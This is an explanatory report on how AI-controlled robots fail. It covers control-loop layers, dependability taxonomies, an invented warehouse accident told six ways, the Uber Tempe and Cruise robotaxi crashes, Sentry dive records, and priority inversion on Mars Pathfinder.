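# How AI-controlled robots fail: errors, lockups, bugs, hacking and unpredictability

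## How an AI controls a robot, and the words for what goes wrong

An AI-controlled robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and moves under the control of software, at least some of which was trained on data. Examples include factory arms, humanoids, walking robots, drones, vacuum cleaners and driverless cars. Because these machines move, a mistake can injure someone before anyone can correct it.

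When an AI-controlled robot fails, people say that it made an error, locked up or had a bug, that someone tampered with it or hacked it, or that it did something nobody expected. Reliability engineering, the discipline of estimating how often machines fail and making them fail less often, suits some of these problems much better than others. To tell which, we need some knowledge of how software moves a machine and more precise terms than these everyday ones.

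### The control loop

Every AI-controlled robot repeats a cycle called the control loop, in which it senses, estimates its situation, decides what to do and moves. For example, a warehouse arm might lift plastic totes from a conveyor onto a shelf. Its cameras record the tote, the shelf and anything else in view, while encoders measure the angle of each joint. State estimation combines these readings to work out where the arm and the objects around it are and how fast they are moving.

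Simple geometry settles much of that for an arm bolted to the floor, but the problem is harder for a walking robot. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, explains that neither the joint encoders nor the inertial sensor in the torso directly measures the body's position or its speed over the ground. The estimator assumes that a planted foot is standing still and calculates the body's speed from the motion of the leg joints. If the foot slips, the estimate is wrong even though every sensor is working.

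Planning then picks a movement, and motor control carries it out. A servo, a small fast controller at each joint, compares the measured angle with the target angle and converts the difference into a torque. The arm's movement changes the sensor readings, and the cycle repeats.

These steps run at different speeds. Motor control is the fastest. According to Franka Robotics' *Franka Control Interface Overview*, the company's arm exchanges commands and measurements with an outside computer 1,000 times a second (1,000 hertz). Deciding what to do takes longer, particularly with a large neural network. *Leap-VLA* (2026) reports that the first version of Helix, the control system of the humanoid maker Figure, ran a 7-billion-parameter model at 7 to 9 hertz and, in the layer below it, an 80-million-parameter network at 200 hertz. In *NebulaVLA* (2026), a system for robot arms, the planning layer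 runs at about 10 hertz and the action layer at about 20.

Systems of this sort are usually vision-language-action models, which are learned controllers that turn camera images and a spoken or written instruction into movements. Many of them produce movements in batches, so the robot acts for a while on an out-of-date image. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026), a benchmark of how well such models cope with changes in a robot's hardware set-up, gives figures for one called OpenVLA-OFT. At 20 hertz the arm takes a new action every 50 milliseconds, but the network processes a new camera image only once every eight actions, or every 400 milliseconds. A person walking at 1.5 metres a second covers 60 centimetres in that time. When the benchmark slowed control to 5 hertz, the gap between images grew to 1.6 seconds, and this gap accounted for about 78 percent of the model's shortfall. For a model that processed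 a new image every five actions, the gap accounted for less of the shortfall and running out of time accounted for more.

In *HWAM* (2026), a control system for humanoids, a vision-language-action model produces a reference movement, and a tracking controller and joint servos below it turn that into motion, adjusting for the body's dynamics. This division of labour is common, but learned software is replacing hand-written code at lower levels. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* (January 2026) reports that a 10-million-parameter network running at 1 kHz now handles balance and contact, in place of 109,504 lines of hand-written C++. An engineer can't trace a fault in that network to a wrong line of code, as they could with the C++.

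The robot still needs plenty of ordinary code to convert the network's output into the units and coordinates that the motors expect, keep time, carry messages between computers and discard commands that are too old. *Physical AI* also separates a protection path from both the task software and local motor control. This path is a channel, sometimes on its own hardware, that can limit or block movement whatever the learned controller proposes.

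### What can fail at each layer

*Physical AI* sorts a robot's failures by the layer where they arise. In condensed form:

| Layer | What can fail | What may follow | What engineers can watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models and planning | Unsafe decisions, joint targets out of reach | Hazardous motion, unintended contact | Broken limits, commands that a safety filter blocks |
| Real-time software | Missed deadlines, blocked processes, stale commands | Late corrections, loss of stability | Rate of missed deadlines, age of commands |
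| Computing hardware | Slowdown from overheating, processor faults | Slower control, interrupted execution | Chip temperature, clock rate |
| Sensors | Overexposed images, drift, lost frames | Missed obstacles, wrong measurements | Share of saturated pixels, frame-drop rate |
| Estimation and control | Diverging estimates, delayed feedback, oscillation | Unstable motion, excessive contact | Mismatch between estimates and measurements |
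| Actuators and transmissions | Stalled motors, overcurrent, overheating, wear | Damaged joints, loss of support | Motor current, temperature |
| Communication | Lost packets, timeouts, mismatched timestamps | Stale feedback, uncoordinated movement | Packet loss, link delay |
| Power and battery | Low voltage, interruption, ageing | Sudden shutdown, a fall or a dropped load | Voltage, results of power-loss tests |

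Only the first row is about the AI's judgement itself. A robot with a flawless model could still hurt somebody through any of the other seven.

A fault in one row can also cause a fault in another. In one of the monograph's examples, a mobile robot drives from a dim room into strong light, and the camera produces washed-out images for a few frames until its automatic exposure adjusts. If the software treats those frames as reliable, obstacle detection may fail, and the planner may then choose a route that is sensible given its information but leads into an obstacle. In another example, a controller that should update every 10 milliseconds takes 100 because other processes are competing for the processor, while momentum and gravity continue to act on the robot.

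The table leaves out causes. A frayed cable, an overloaded network or someone jamming the signal can all cause packet loss, and the packet-loss counter doesn't show which one did.

### Fault, error and failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, distinguishes between faults, errors and failures, words that are used interchangeably in ordinary speech. A fault is the cause of a problem, such as a wrong line of code or a broken sensor. An error is a part of the system's internal state, such as a wrong value, that may lead to a failure. A failure occurs when the system's observable behaviour departs from what it should be.

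A fault can lie dormant for years. It becomes active when an input or condition causes it to produce an error. The error may spread from one value to the next, or it may have no further effect because the program overwrites the bad value or never uses it. The system fails only if the error affects its external behavior.

The chain repeats at the next level up, since one component's failure is a fault for whatever depends on it. The washed-out camera's unusable frames are a failure of the camera and an external fault for the obstacle detector. The empty space on the robot's map where an obstacle stands is an error, and the collision is the robot's failure. Investigators who disagree about whether "the camera failed" or "the robot failed" may be describing different points on the chain.

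Avižienis and colleagues also sort failures by what goes wrong with the output. In a content failure, the output is wrong, as when an arm moves to the wrong place. In a timing failure, the output comes too early or too late. In a halt, all activity stops. In an erratic failure, output continues but makes no sense in either content or timing, as when an arm twitches at random. Any of these can happen with or without a warning, and an arm that stops and lights a red lamp is a different hazard from one that stops silently and may start again.

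A Franka arm briefly substitutes for late commands, then stops if the delays continue. According to Franka Robotics' *Minimum system and network requirements*, the message's round trip over the network, the outside computer's calculation and the robot's own processing must together take less than one millisecond. If a command misses that limit, the robot drops it and either extends the previous movement at constant acceleration or applies the last torques again. After 20 dropped packets in a row, or about a fiftieth of a second, it stops and reports a communication error. Without such a cut-off, the robot could go on filling gaps this way, and *Physical AI* warns that repeating the last command indefinitely is especially dangerous when that command is a velocity or a torque.

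Under the 2004 taxonomy, a system can do exactly what its specification requires and still fail, because the specification did not adequately describe what people needed. Avižienis and colleagues acknowledge that people can therefore disagree about whether a system has failed. This matters a good deal for learned controllers such as vision-language-action models, because nobody writes down most of what they should do, whereas hand-written software at least has a specification to consult.

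The taxonomy first divides human-made faults by objective. A malicious fault comes from someone who wanted to cause harm. Non-malicious faults include mistakes, which people make without noticing, and bad decisions, which they make on purpose without seeing the consequences, such as leaving out a protection to save money. Either can be an accident or a sign of incompetence, and Avižienis and colleagues think a board of inquiry or a court may have to decide which. They call a malicious fault from outside an attack. To succeed, an attack usually needs a vulnerability, meaning an internal fault that lets the outside one do harm. That internal fault is often non-malicious, so much hacking relies on ordinary bugs.

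### Random and systematic failures

Safety engineers also classify failures by whether they can be given a rate. *Failures and Failure Classification*, by Lundteigen and Rausand, quotes the definition of a random hardware failure in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics. Such a failure occurs at a random time and results from degradation of the hardware. Engineers can give it a failure rate, which is constant during a component's useful life but changes while the part is new or wearing out. A systematic failure, in the definition that Electropedia's *systematic failure* (2014) takes from the same standard, is "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause". Only a change to the design, manufacturing process, operating procedures or similar factors can eliminate it. The ILO Encyclopaedia, a reference work on safety at work, attributes random failures to wear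 and tear, and systematic failures to mistakes in specification and design.

If a robot arm's gearbox fails on average once in 50,000 hours of running, a company with 1,000 arms in constant use can expect a failure about every 50 hours. It can stock spares accordingly, without knowing which arm will fail next. A wrong line of code has no such failure rate of its own. It causes the same failure whenever the conditions that trigger it recur, and a new copy of the software contains the same error.

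In practice the two can be hard to tell apart, because a fault that engineers struggle to reproduce looks random from outside. Avižienis and colleagues observe that most of the faults left in large, complex software are hard to reproduce because they depend on rare combinations of internal state and outside requests.

Learned controllers make this worse. Their failures are systematic by the standard's definition, because nothing in the network wears out and a robot that meets the same situation again will tend to fail again until somebody changes the training data or the weights. But developers usually report performance as a success rate over a number of trials, which looks like the complement of a random failure rate. The success rate depends heavily on the mix of situations in the test, so it will be different in a warehouse with a different mix.

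### Six words that answer different questions

The six everyday categories mix different kinds of things. A bug is a cause, a fault that developers unintentionally introduce in requirements, code, settings or updates. An error is an internal state. A lockup is outward behaviour, in which the robot, or a part it depends on, stops responding in time.

Malicious corruption and real-time takeover are both attacks, but they differ in who controls the robot when the harm happens. In malicious corruption, someone alters the robot's software, settings, model or inputs, and the robot then acts wrongly by itself. In a real-time takeover, an intruder sends live commands in place of the robot's own controller or its rightful operator.

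Unlike the other terms, unpredictability describes what people know about the robot. A robot is unpredictable when its designers or bystanders cannot say beforehand what it will do in a given situation. An unpredictable robot can run for years without doing harm, and some failures are predictable, such as one that happens at the same spot every morning.

The categories therefore overlap. A bug can cause a lockup, just as an infection can cause a fever, so one incident can be both. If a register allows only one category per incident, its counts will depend on who fills it in.

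### One blow, six histories

The differences are easier to see in an invented accident in which the warehouse arm strikes a worker on the shoulder as she leans in to free a jammed tote.

Perhaps a forklift bumped the camera mount the day before and turned it by two degrees. At a distance of three metres, that shifts everything in view by about ten centimetres, so the arm's estimate of the worker's position is off by the same amount. The planner leaves a gap that would be safe if the estimate were right. This is an error in a robot that is otherwise running normally.

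In another version of the accident, the program that processes the camera images froze half a second before she leaned in. The motor layer received no new commands, so it kept following the last velocity command. This is a lockup, even though the arm never stopped moving. The robot had no watchdog, an independent timer that halts the robot if the controller stops sending signals. A watchdog might have prevented the blow.

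A bug could have the same result. A developer mistakenly put the rule that slows the arm near people in code that runs only while the gripper is holding a tote. Every test used a loaded gripper, so none revealed the mistake. The gripper was empty when the worker leaned in, so the arm didn't slow down.

Now suppose that a contractor, angry about being fired, edited the settings three weeks earlier so that the person detector ignores anyone in an orange vest. When the arm hits her, he is at home asleep, and the robot is acting by itself on corrupted settings.

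In a takeover, an attacker controls the robot in real time. He has found an open maintenance port and is using it to drive the arm joint by joint. The robot's own software has located the worker correctly, but its commands no longer reach the motors.

In the remaining history, the worker was carrying a roll of reflective foil, and the learned controller took a wide path round the side instead of the short path over the conveyor that it had taken in forty thousand earlier lifts. There was no broken part, coding mistake or intruder. When engineers replay the recording through the controller afterwards, they get the wide path again, though none of them could have predicted it the day before.

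The same injury occurs in all six cases, but each needs a different repair. Five can be fixed by remounting a camera, fitting a timer, moving a line of code, restoring the settings or closing a port. The foil case has no equally complete fix, because retraining the controller on foil solves only that problem, and nobody knows what the next strange object will be.

Bugs and corruption are particularly hard to tell apart after the fact. A careless developer could have made exactly the same edit as the contractor by accident. Avižienis and colleagues distinguish the two by the objective of whoever made the change, which the settings file does not record.

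Real accidents can easily mix the histories. Suppose the contractor gets in because a developer left a default password in place. His edit contains a typing mistake that crashes the image program, and the arm carries on with its last command. "Bug", "corruption" and "lockup" all describe that accident correctly, and so does "error", because the motor layer was working from an out-of-date picture.

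### Earlier classifications

Older schemes mostly classify failures by a single criterion. Neumann's 1994 table sorts computer risks by their source. *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (Scott and Yampolskiy, 2019) reproduces it. Its ten entries include requirements, system design, hardware and software implementation, inadvertent mistakes in use, wilful misuse, equipment malfunction, the natural environment and faulty upgrades. What people casually call a bug could fall under at least four of these. Corruption and takeover share the entry for wilful misuse, and a lockup has no entry because the table lists causes rather than effects.

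Scott and Yampolskiy found the list too broad in some respects and too narrow in others. They left out hardware, partly because they thought it increasingly irrelevant as software becomes independent of the machine it runs on. That reasoning may hold for a hiring algorithm but not for robots, since four of the eight layers in the *Physical AI* table are hardware.

Scott and Yampolskiy's own scheme rates each failure on several dimensions: its consequences, how preventable it was, the stage of development at which it was introduced, and the degree of human intention behind it (accidental, negligent, intentional or malicious). In one case, a robot at a car plant grabbed a worker instead of a part and crushed him. The scheme classifies this as physical harm to an individual, negligent, preventable with some difficulty, and introduced at the design stage. Rating an incident on several dimensions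 handles overlap much better than giving it a single label, but Scott and Yampolskiy admit that the ratings for intention and preventability are partly subjective.

*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (2019), by Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues at Microsoft and Harvard, divides failures into those an adversary causes and those nobody intended. It lists eleven intentional kinds and six unintentional ones. Seven of the eleven attacks involve no break-in in the traditional sense. For instance, the attacker may just show the system a specially made object, so a robot's inputs can be corrupt while its software remains untouched.

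Their unintentional failures occur when a learning system produces a result that is formally correct but completely unsafe. The foil fits this definition as a case of what they call distributional shift, in which the system meets surroundings unlike those it was tested in. The bumped camera fits reasonably well too, since their examples of common corruptions include tilted images. The frozen image program and the misplaced slow-down rule fall outside the scheme because neither is a fault in anything the system learned. The man at the maintenance port also falls outside it, because he never needed to touch the model.

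## Errors in a robot that keeps running

A robot can act on wrong information about the world while every part of it is working. The control loop still runs and the motors still follow their commands, but those commands are based on a wrong value. The wrong value can enter at any stage of the loop, and the harm it does depends largely on whether a check catches it before it reaches the motors.

### How a wrong value gets in

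Every sensor reading contains some noise, and calculation can magnify it. Suppose a laser scanner measures the distance to a wall with a typical error of 2 centimetres. To calculate speed, the software subtracts two readings taken a twentieth of a second apart and divides by the time between them. The typical error in the speed is more than half a metre per second, a large share of walking pace. Averaging over more readings reduces the noise but delays the result. It doesn't correct for a bent mount or a drifting sensor, because these faults push every reading the same way.

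Recognition software then labels what the sensors detect. A wrong label matters mainly because it leads to wrong assumptions. Software that labels a person as a parked car will predict that the person won't move.

The robot can also be wrong about where it is. Underwater robots can't receive satellite signals, so they often work out their position by adding up their own movements. A heading error of one degree puts the robot about 17 metres from where it should be after a kilometre, although no single movement looked wrong. *Underwater Embodied Intelligence for Autonomous Robots* (2026), a survey, describes how such small biases build up over long missions into drifting paths and inconsistent maps.

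A robot can measure everything correctly and still wrongly predict what others will do, as when a pedestrian turns back halfway across a road. Its planner may also choose a swerve that is too tight for the tyres, or one that was possible when it was calculated but is no longer possible by the time the wheels turn.

Finally, a stray charged particle or an electrical disturbance can corrupt a correct number in the computer's memory by flipping a single bit from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. If the target angle for a joint is 45 degrees, the memory stores it in binary as 00101101. Flipping the last bit gives 44 degrees, a difference too small to notice. Flipping the second bit from the left gives 109 degrees, and the arm swings far past its target. Error-correcting memory repairs single-bit flips like these.

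The later stages of the loop usually have no way to detect a wrong value. If the joint can reach 109 degrees, a mistaken command to move there is still valid, and the servo will carry it out accurately. The next sensor reading soon overwrites many errors, but the dangerous ones persist or compound. According to the same survey, errors in underwater robots rarely stay in one layer and often grow as they pass from perception to planning to control, where a distorted plan can cause aggressive or unstable movement. The size of the original error therefore doesn't reliably predict the damage.

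### Detected errors and silent ones

An error is detected when a check flags it, and silent when no check does. The robot can respond to a detected error by discarding the faulty reading, slowing down, entering a safe state or calling for remote assistance. If the error is silent, the robot carries on without slowing down.

Wrong data is harder to detect than missing data. A flooded depth sensor that stops reporting leaves an obvious gap, but one that reads three metres too shallow produces numbers that look normal. A range check would catch a 109-degree command sent to a joint that stops at 90 degrees, but not one sent to a joint that can turn that far. Neural network errors can also be hard to detect, because a network can give a wrong label a high confidence score.

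Two of the best-documented accidents with self-driving cars began with silent errors. In both, the car had reported no fault in its own systems before it struck a pedestrian.

### Tempe, March 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo Uber was using to test its driving software, with a person behind the wheel to supervise it, struck and killed her. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed what the software had calculated. The timeline below condenses the one in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The first label came from radar and the rest from lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances.

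| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between standing still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
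| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from where objects with that label usually go and where this one had been so far. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the earlier positions. Without them it couldn't measure speed, so it often treated Herzberg as standing still. When a label lasted long enough, it predicted that she would travel along the lane like traffic. Neither prediction had her walking across the road. The car tracked her until the crash, and a line through the discarded positions would have led into the car's path.

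The car had enough room to stop. The software limited braking to 7 metres per second squared, and limited how quickly braking could build up. Within those limits, and ignoring any delay in the brakes, a car at 45 miles an hour needs roughly 42 metres to stop. The car was 74 metres from the point of collision when the software predicted, 3.9 seconds before impact, that a vehicle was moving along the next lane.

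The software planned to steer around the object 1.5 seconds before impact, but at 1.2 seconds the object was fully in the car's path and steering around it was no longer possible. The software classed this as an emergency, which triggered a one-second delay before braking so that it could check the hazard or the human operator could take over. Uber had added the delay because it worried that false alarms would cause needless hard braking. The operator got no warning when the delay began. By the time it ended, the braking the software was allowed to use could no longer prevent a collision, and the design did not allow hard braking just to reduce the force of one. The car sounded an alert and began to slow gradually 0.2 seconds before it hit her at 39 miles an hour.

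The operator had been looking down at her phone, which was streaming a television show. The NTSB gave her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's weak risk assessment and poor oversight of its operators among the contributing factors. A few months earlier, Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one. It had also set Volvo's emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving.

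Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing. When Uber resumed testing in Pittsburgh that December, its updated software kept an object's past positions when it relabeled the object, allowed for pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks, and braked in emergencies without the earlier delay. Volvo's emergency braking now stayed on. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the collision. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation (NHPR, *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, 2023). Prosecutors had declined to charge Uber.

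### San Francisco, October 2023

The second accident involved an empty robotaxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes and filed a partly redacted copy of Exponent's analysis with California's utilities regulator (Cruise, 2024).

On the evening of 2 October 2023, the robotaxi and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a traffic light. A woman was crossing ahead of them against the signal. She passed through the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The robotaxi's software predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it checked those paths only for conflicts with the robotaxi's own path. The Nissan hit her and threw her in front of the robotaxi.

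She landed 0.78 seconds before the robotaxi reached her. By then its software was no longer tracking her consistently and detected only that something occupied the space ahead. It commanded the car to brake 0.25 seconds before impact. The car hit her at 18.6 miles an hour, and a front wheel ran over her.

The collision detector then made the error that caused the dragging. It used the object's last tracked position to determine which part of the car had been hit. The lidar sensors used for tracking detected only the woman's raised leg, which was bent out toward the neighbouring lane, so the recorded position was wrong and the software classified the impact as a side collision. After a frontal collision with a person, the car would have made an emergency stop and stayed there, but its rule for a side collision was to pull over to the outermost lane.

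The car was already in the outermost lane, but the map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software did not accept the spot as a place to stop. After standing still for less than a tenth of a second, the car moved off with the woman underneath and dragged her about 6 metres, at up to 7.7 miles an hour. Her legs were visible to a side camera throughout. The software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them.

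Her body resisted the car's motion, so the left rear wheel turned differently from the other three. When the accumulated difference grew large enough, the software treated it as a malfunction and stopped the car, still without recognising that anyone was there.

The changing labels caused the harm in Tempe, but they mattered much less after the impact in San Francisco, because Cruise's collision software treated every object that wasn't a vehicle as a person. Exponent found that the wrong position contributed to the dragging and that the loss of the "pedestrian" label did not.

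Analysts disagree about whether the robotaxi could have avoided hitting her. Exponent judged that a reasonable human driver probably could not have, and that the collision may have been unavoidable for the car too. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024), a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, draws a harsher conclusion from the same data. Exponent's own calculation shows that braking at the moment she landed would have prevented contact, but the car's braking command came half a second later. Koopman also notes that the robotaxi had more than doubled its speed while she was walking across its lane. His criticism is more useful to engineers, because companies promote these cars on their fast reactions, and matching a surprised human driver is a low standard for them. The dragging is not in dispute. Exponent accepted that an attentive driver would have known that something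 had hit the car and would not have driven on without looking. Koopman argues that the car should at least have needed approval from remote assistance before moving again. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already pulling over by then.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, accusing the company of failing to disclose the dragging. In November Cruise recalled the software on 950 cars, saying the updated version would have kept the car stationary. A year later it agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine and admitted giving federal regulators a false report that left out the dragging (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, 2024). Fortune (2024) had reported in September that Cruise would also pay a $1.5 million civil penalty for incomplete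 crash reporting. In December General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand (Fortune, 2024).

### Checking one measurement against another

The wheel comparison that finally stopped the Cruise car is an example of cross-checking, the main defence against silent errors. The robot measures the same quantity in two ways and raises an alarm if the results differ by more than noise can explain.

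Suppose a delivery robot measures its speed as 1.0 metre a second from its wheels, but 0.2 from a laser scanner that tracks its movement past the walls. If the two measurements have independent random errors, with typical sizes (standard deviations) of 0.06 and 0.08 metres a second, the standard deviation of their difference is √(0.06² + 0.08²) = 0.1. The measurements differ by 0.8, or eight standard deviations. Random error almost never produces a gap that large, so the software flags it.

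Setting the alarm limit is a compromise between false alarms and missed errors. If the noise follows a bell curve, about one comparison in 370 will show a difference of more than three standard deviations even when nothing is wrong. At 100 comparisons a second, a limit of three standard deviations would cause a false alarm roughly every four seconds. With a limit of five, false alarms come about five hours apart, but the check misses smaller errors. Engineers can also require the disagreement to last or build up before the robot reacts, which delays the response. Cruise's check used an accumulated difference and took effect four seconds after the car had started to pull over.

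A flag shows that two measurements disagree, but not which is wrong. The delivery robot's wheels may be spinning on ice, or the scanner may have locked onto a van moving alongside instead of the wall. A third source can show which measurement is wrong. Without one, the robot should act on the measurement that calls for more caution, or stop.

The check also depends on the two estimates coming from separate sources. A robot might calculate its speed twice from one camera, first by following corners in the image and then with a neural network. If the camera's clock records half the true time between frames, both methods will give 1.0 metres a second when the robot is moving at 0.5. The difference between them is zero, so the error goes undetected. This is a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables supposedly independent parts together.

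Software can also compare an estimate with its recent ones. In Tempe, the car's software kept changing its label for an object for more than a second, though real objects don't turn from one kind of thing into another. A monitor could have treated those changes as a sign that the software had not identified what was ahead, and slowed the car until it had.

### What went wrong on 445 dives

Investigators study road accidents because someone was hurt, but records of a robot's uneventful days also help show how ordinary errors and failures are distributed. *What Matters for Designing Reliable Systems*, by Thierauf and Scheutz, uses dive reports from Sentry, a deep-sea research robot operated by the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution. The reports cover 445 deployments, totalling roughly 5,400 hours and 12,000 kilometres.

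Two language models read the written account of each dive and answered set questions about it. They gave the same answer in 264 of 387 multi-step classifications, and Thierauf and Scheutz decided the other 123 themselves. The scheme describes each failure by its cause (hardware, software, environment or human), the conditions under which it occurred, and its effect. A failure may end the mission, make the robot deviate from its intended behaviour, or slowly wear something down without visible change in behaviour.

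They counted any departure from the planned mission as a failure event, even a change the crew made because of bad weather. This is broader than the sense of "failure" used so far. At least one such event occurred on 192 dives, or 43 percent. Only 24 of those dives ended early, about one for every 225 hours of operation. On the other 168, the robot or its operators dealt with the problem and completed the mission.

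Hardware was the most common cause, as expected for a machine that works under great pressure, but no single cause accounted for most failures. The software problems included duplicate processes that kept critical sensor data from reaching the navigation system. Most failures were intermittent, such as a program that crashed and restarted or a gap in navigation while a sensor was out of range, but more than one in five were constant. Thierauf and Scheutz give no percentages for each cause, and they acknowledge that written reports are weak evidence of what caused the failures.

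A single problem can cross categories. On one dive, the crew had attached a methane sensor to the outside of Sentry, and at speeds above 0.6 metres a second the sensor's uneven drag made the robot wander off its survey lines. Neither the sensor nor the steering was broken. The crew limited the robot's speed on the following dives.

Thierauf and Scheutz recommend monitoring for all four kinds of cause, because a robot that checks only its hardware would miss a substantial share of failures. They also want the robot to record what else was happening at the time. A sensor that always cuts out halfway through a dive may appear to fail because of depth when someone has actually set it to switch off after a fixed period. A robot that has connected a failure with a condition can plan around it, for instance by leaving off a power channel that overloads the rest of its electrical system. They leave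 building such monitors to later work. Their case for monitoring is strongest for robots that nobody can reach to inspect.

### Is a misrecognition a bug?

Suppose a delivery robot's neural network mistakes a person standing under a tree for a shadow, and the robot drives into her. The developers check the program and find that every line worked as intended. The wrong label is an error, and the collision is a failure. It is less clear whether the fault that caused them is a bug.

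There is a good case for calling this failure a bug. The developers set out to build a robot that avoids people, and this one didn't. They chose the training images and the threshold at which a dark patch counts as a person. They did not intend the result, and the likely remedy is a software update. A bug can lie in requirements or settings as well as in code, so the failure can be a bug even if no line of code is faulty. Regulators already treat failures this way. Exponent found no software fault behind the Cruise accident, yet NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which closed the US road safety regulator's investigation, describes the recall as one for a defect in the driving software.

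One argument against calling a wrong label a bug is that a developer can normally find a bug and remove it, leaving a program that works. A network's wrong label comes from millions of numbers acting together, none of them wrong by itself. Retraining the network on people under trees also changes its answers to other images, including some it used to get right. Some mistakes are unavoidable, since at dusk a person and a shadow can produce nearly the same pixels. If every wrong label is a bug, every recognition system will always have many bugs, and the word no longer helps developers decide what to repair. Koopman therefore separates "functional insufficiencies", where a system works as built but is not good enough for its task, from defects in implementation.

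The most workable test for a bug is whether the developers made a particular choice that they should have made differently. If they trained the network without any pictures of people in shade, or raised the threshold to stop the robot halting for shadows, that choice is a bug in the ordinary sense. If the training images were representative and the mislabelled image was ambiguous, the error is a limitation of the network. The next step is then to examine the rest of the robot and find out why one wrong label was enough to send it forward.

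The Tempe crash involved both kinds of fault. The network's uncertainty about a woman pushing a bicycle at night was a limitation to be expected in a test vehicle. The rule that discarded her past positions whenever the label changed was a bug, even though the software followed it exactly as people had written it. Better training might have made the labels for people with bicycles more stable, but the rule would still have affected other objects that the software could not identify.

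## Lockups and unresponsive robots

A robot may stop responding because its program has crashed, is running without making progress, or is working properly but waiting for an answer from a person. These look the same from the outside, since the robot either stands still or keeps moving on its last command. Restarting the software can get a crashed program running again, but it doesn't help when the program is waiting for an answer.

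### Crashes, hangs and other ways to get stuck

A program crashes when it ends unexpectedly, for example because it tried to use memory that belongs to another program. It hangs when it stays loaded but stops doing its work, perhaps because it is stuck in an endless loop. Crashes are easier to handle because the operating system can detect that the program has ended and restart it, while a hung program still appears in the list of running programs.

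In a deadlock, two or more programs each hold something that another one needs. Suppose an arm's planning program has locked the map and is waiting for the camera, while its vision program has locked the camera and is waiting for the map. Neither can continue. Developers can prevent this by making every program take the locks in the same order, so that whichever program gets the map first can also get the camera.

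In a livelock, the programs keep reacting to each other but make no progress. For example, two delivery robots meet in a corridor, both swerve toward the window, then both swerve back toward the wall, and repeat this until someone moves one of them. A random pause before each swerve usually breaks the pattern. Livelocks are hard to detect because the motors are turning and the processor is busy.

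A program misses a deadline when it produces a correct result too late. If a walking robot's foot will land in 20 milliseconds, a program that needs 30 to work out where to put it is useless. Robots can usually tolerate one late result, as the Franka arm does, but enough in a row amount to a lockup.

These failures usually come from bugs, although an attacker can also cause a lockup by shutting out the operator. A robot can also stop responding when its software is working as designed, either because it is waiting for an answer from outside or because its planner has rejected every available move. Priority inversion, described first, is the least intuitive way for a program to get stuck.

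### Priority inversion on Mars Pathfinder

NASA's Mars Pathfinder landed on 4 July 1997. A few days later, soon after it began gathering weather data, its computer started resetting itself (Jones, 1997, *What really happened on Mars Rover Pathfinder*). Reeves, who led the spacecraft's software team, replied with a first-hand account in *What really happened on Mars?* (1997).

The computer ran many tasks on one processor. Each task had a priority, and a task with a higher priority could interrupt one with a lower priority. Tasks also shared some resources, which they protected with locks that only one task could hold at a time. An urgent task might therefore have to wait for a minor one to finish with a shared resource, but normally only for a moment. On Mars the wait grew much longer, in these steps:

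1. The weather task, which had low priority, took a lock on a software channel for passing data between tasks.
2. Before it released the lock, tasks of medium priority became ready to run and interrupted it.
3. A high-priority task, which distributed data from the spacecraft's instruments, needed the same lock and had to wait for the weather task.
4. The weather task couldn't finish, because the medium-priority tasks were using the processor. The high-priority task was now in effect waiting for them as well, although they had no use for the lock.
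5. A regular check found that the high-priority task had not finished on time, and it reset the computer.

No task had crashed, and each would have worked properly alone. The check in the last step was the spacecraft's watchdog, which forced at least four resets, according to Delta's *The case of Mysterious System Resets on Mars Pathfinder*. Each reset got the spacecraft running again but didn't fix the fault, so the lockup came back whenever the same timing of tasks recurred.

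Reeves's team had seen the problem before landing but could not make it happen again. After the resets on Mars, the engineers ran the same activities repeatedly on a duplicate system on Earth until it failed too. They fixed the problem from Earth by switching on priority inheritance, an option the operating system already offered. With this option on, a task that holds a lock temporarily runs at the priority of the most urgent task waiting for that lock. In the third step above, the weather task would have moved ahead of the medium-priority tasks, finished its work and released the lock. In *Re*, a note to the same mailing list, Schneider (1998) credits a paper by Sha, Rajkumar and Lehoczky that had analysed the problem years earlier.

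### Heartbeats, watchdogs and resets

A watchdog is a timer that triggers a reset or a stop if the controller doesn't keep restarting it with a regular signal, called a heartbeat. Engineers often put the watchdog on a separate chip with its own clock, so that whatever freezes the controller doesn't freeze the watchdog too.

If a small background program sends the heartbeat, the signal will continue after the main controller has hung. A safer design sends a heartbeat only at the end of a full control cycle, once the controller has read fresh sensor data and issued a command.

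The length of the countdown, or timeout, determines how far a robot travels before it stops. If the robot moves at speed *v*, the timeout is *t* and the brakes slow it at a rate *a*, the stopping distance is

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*)

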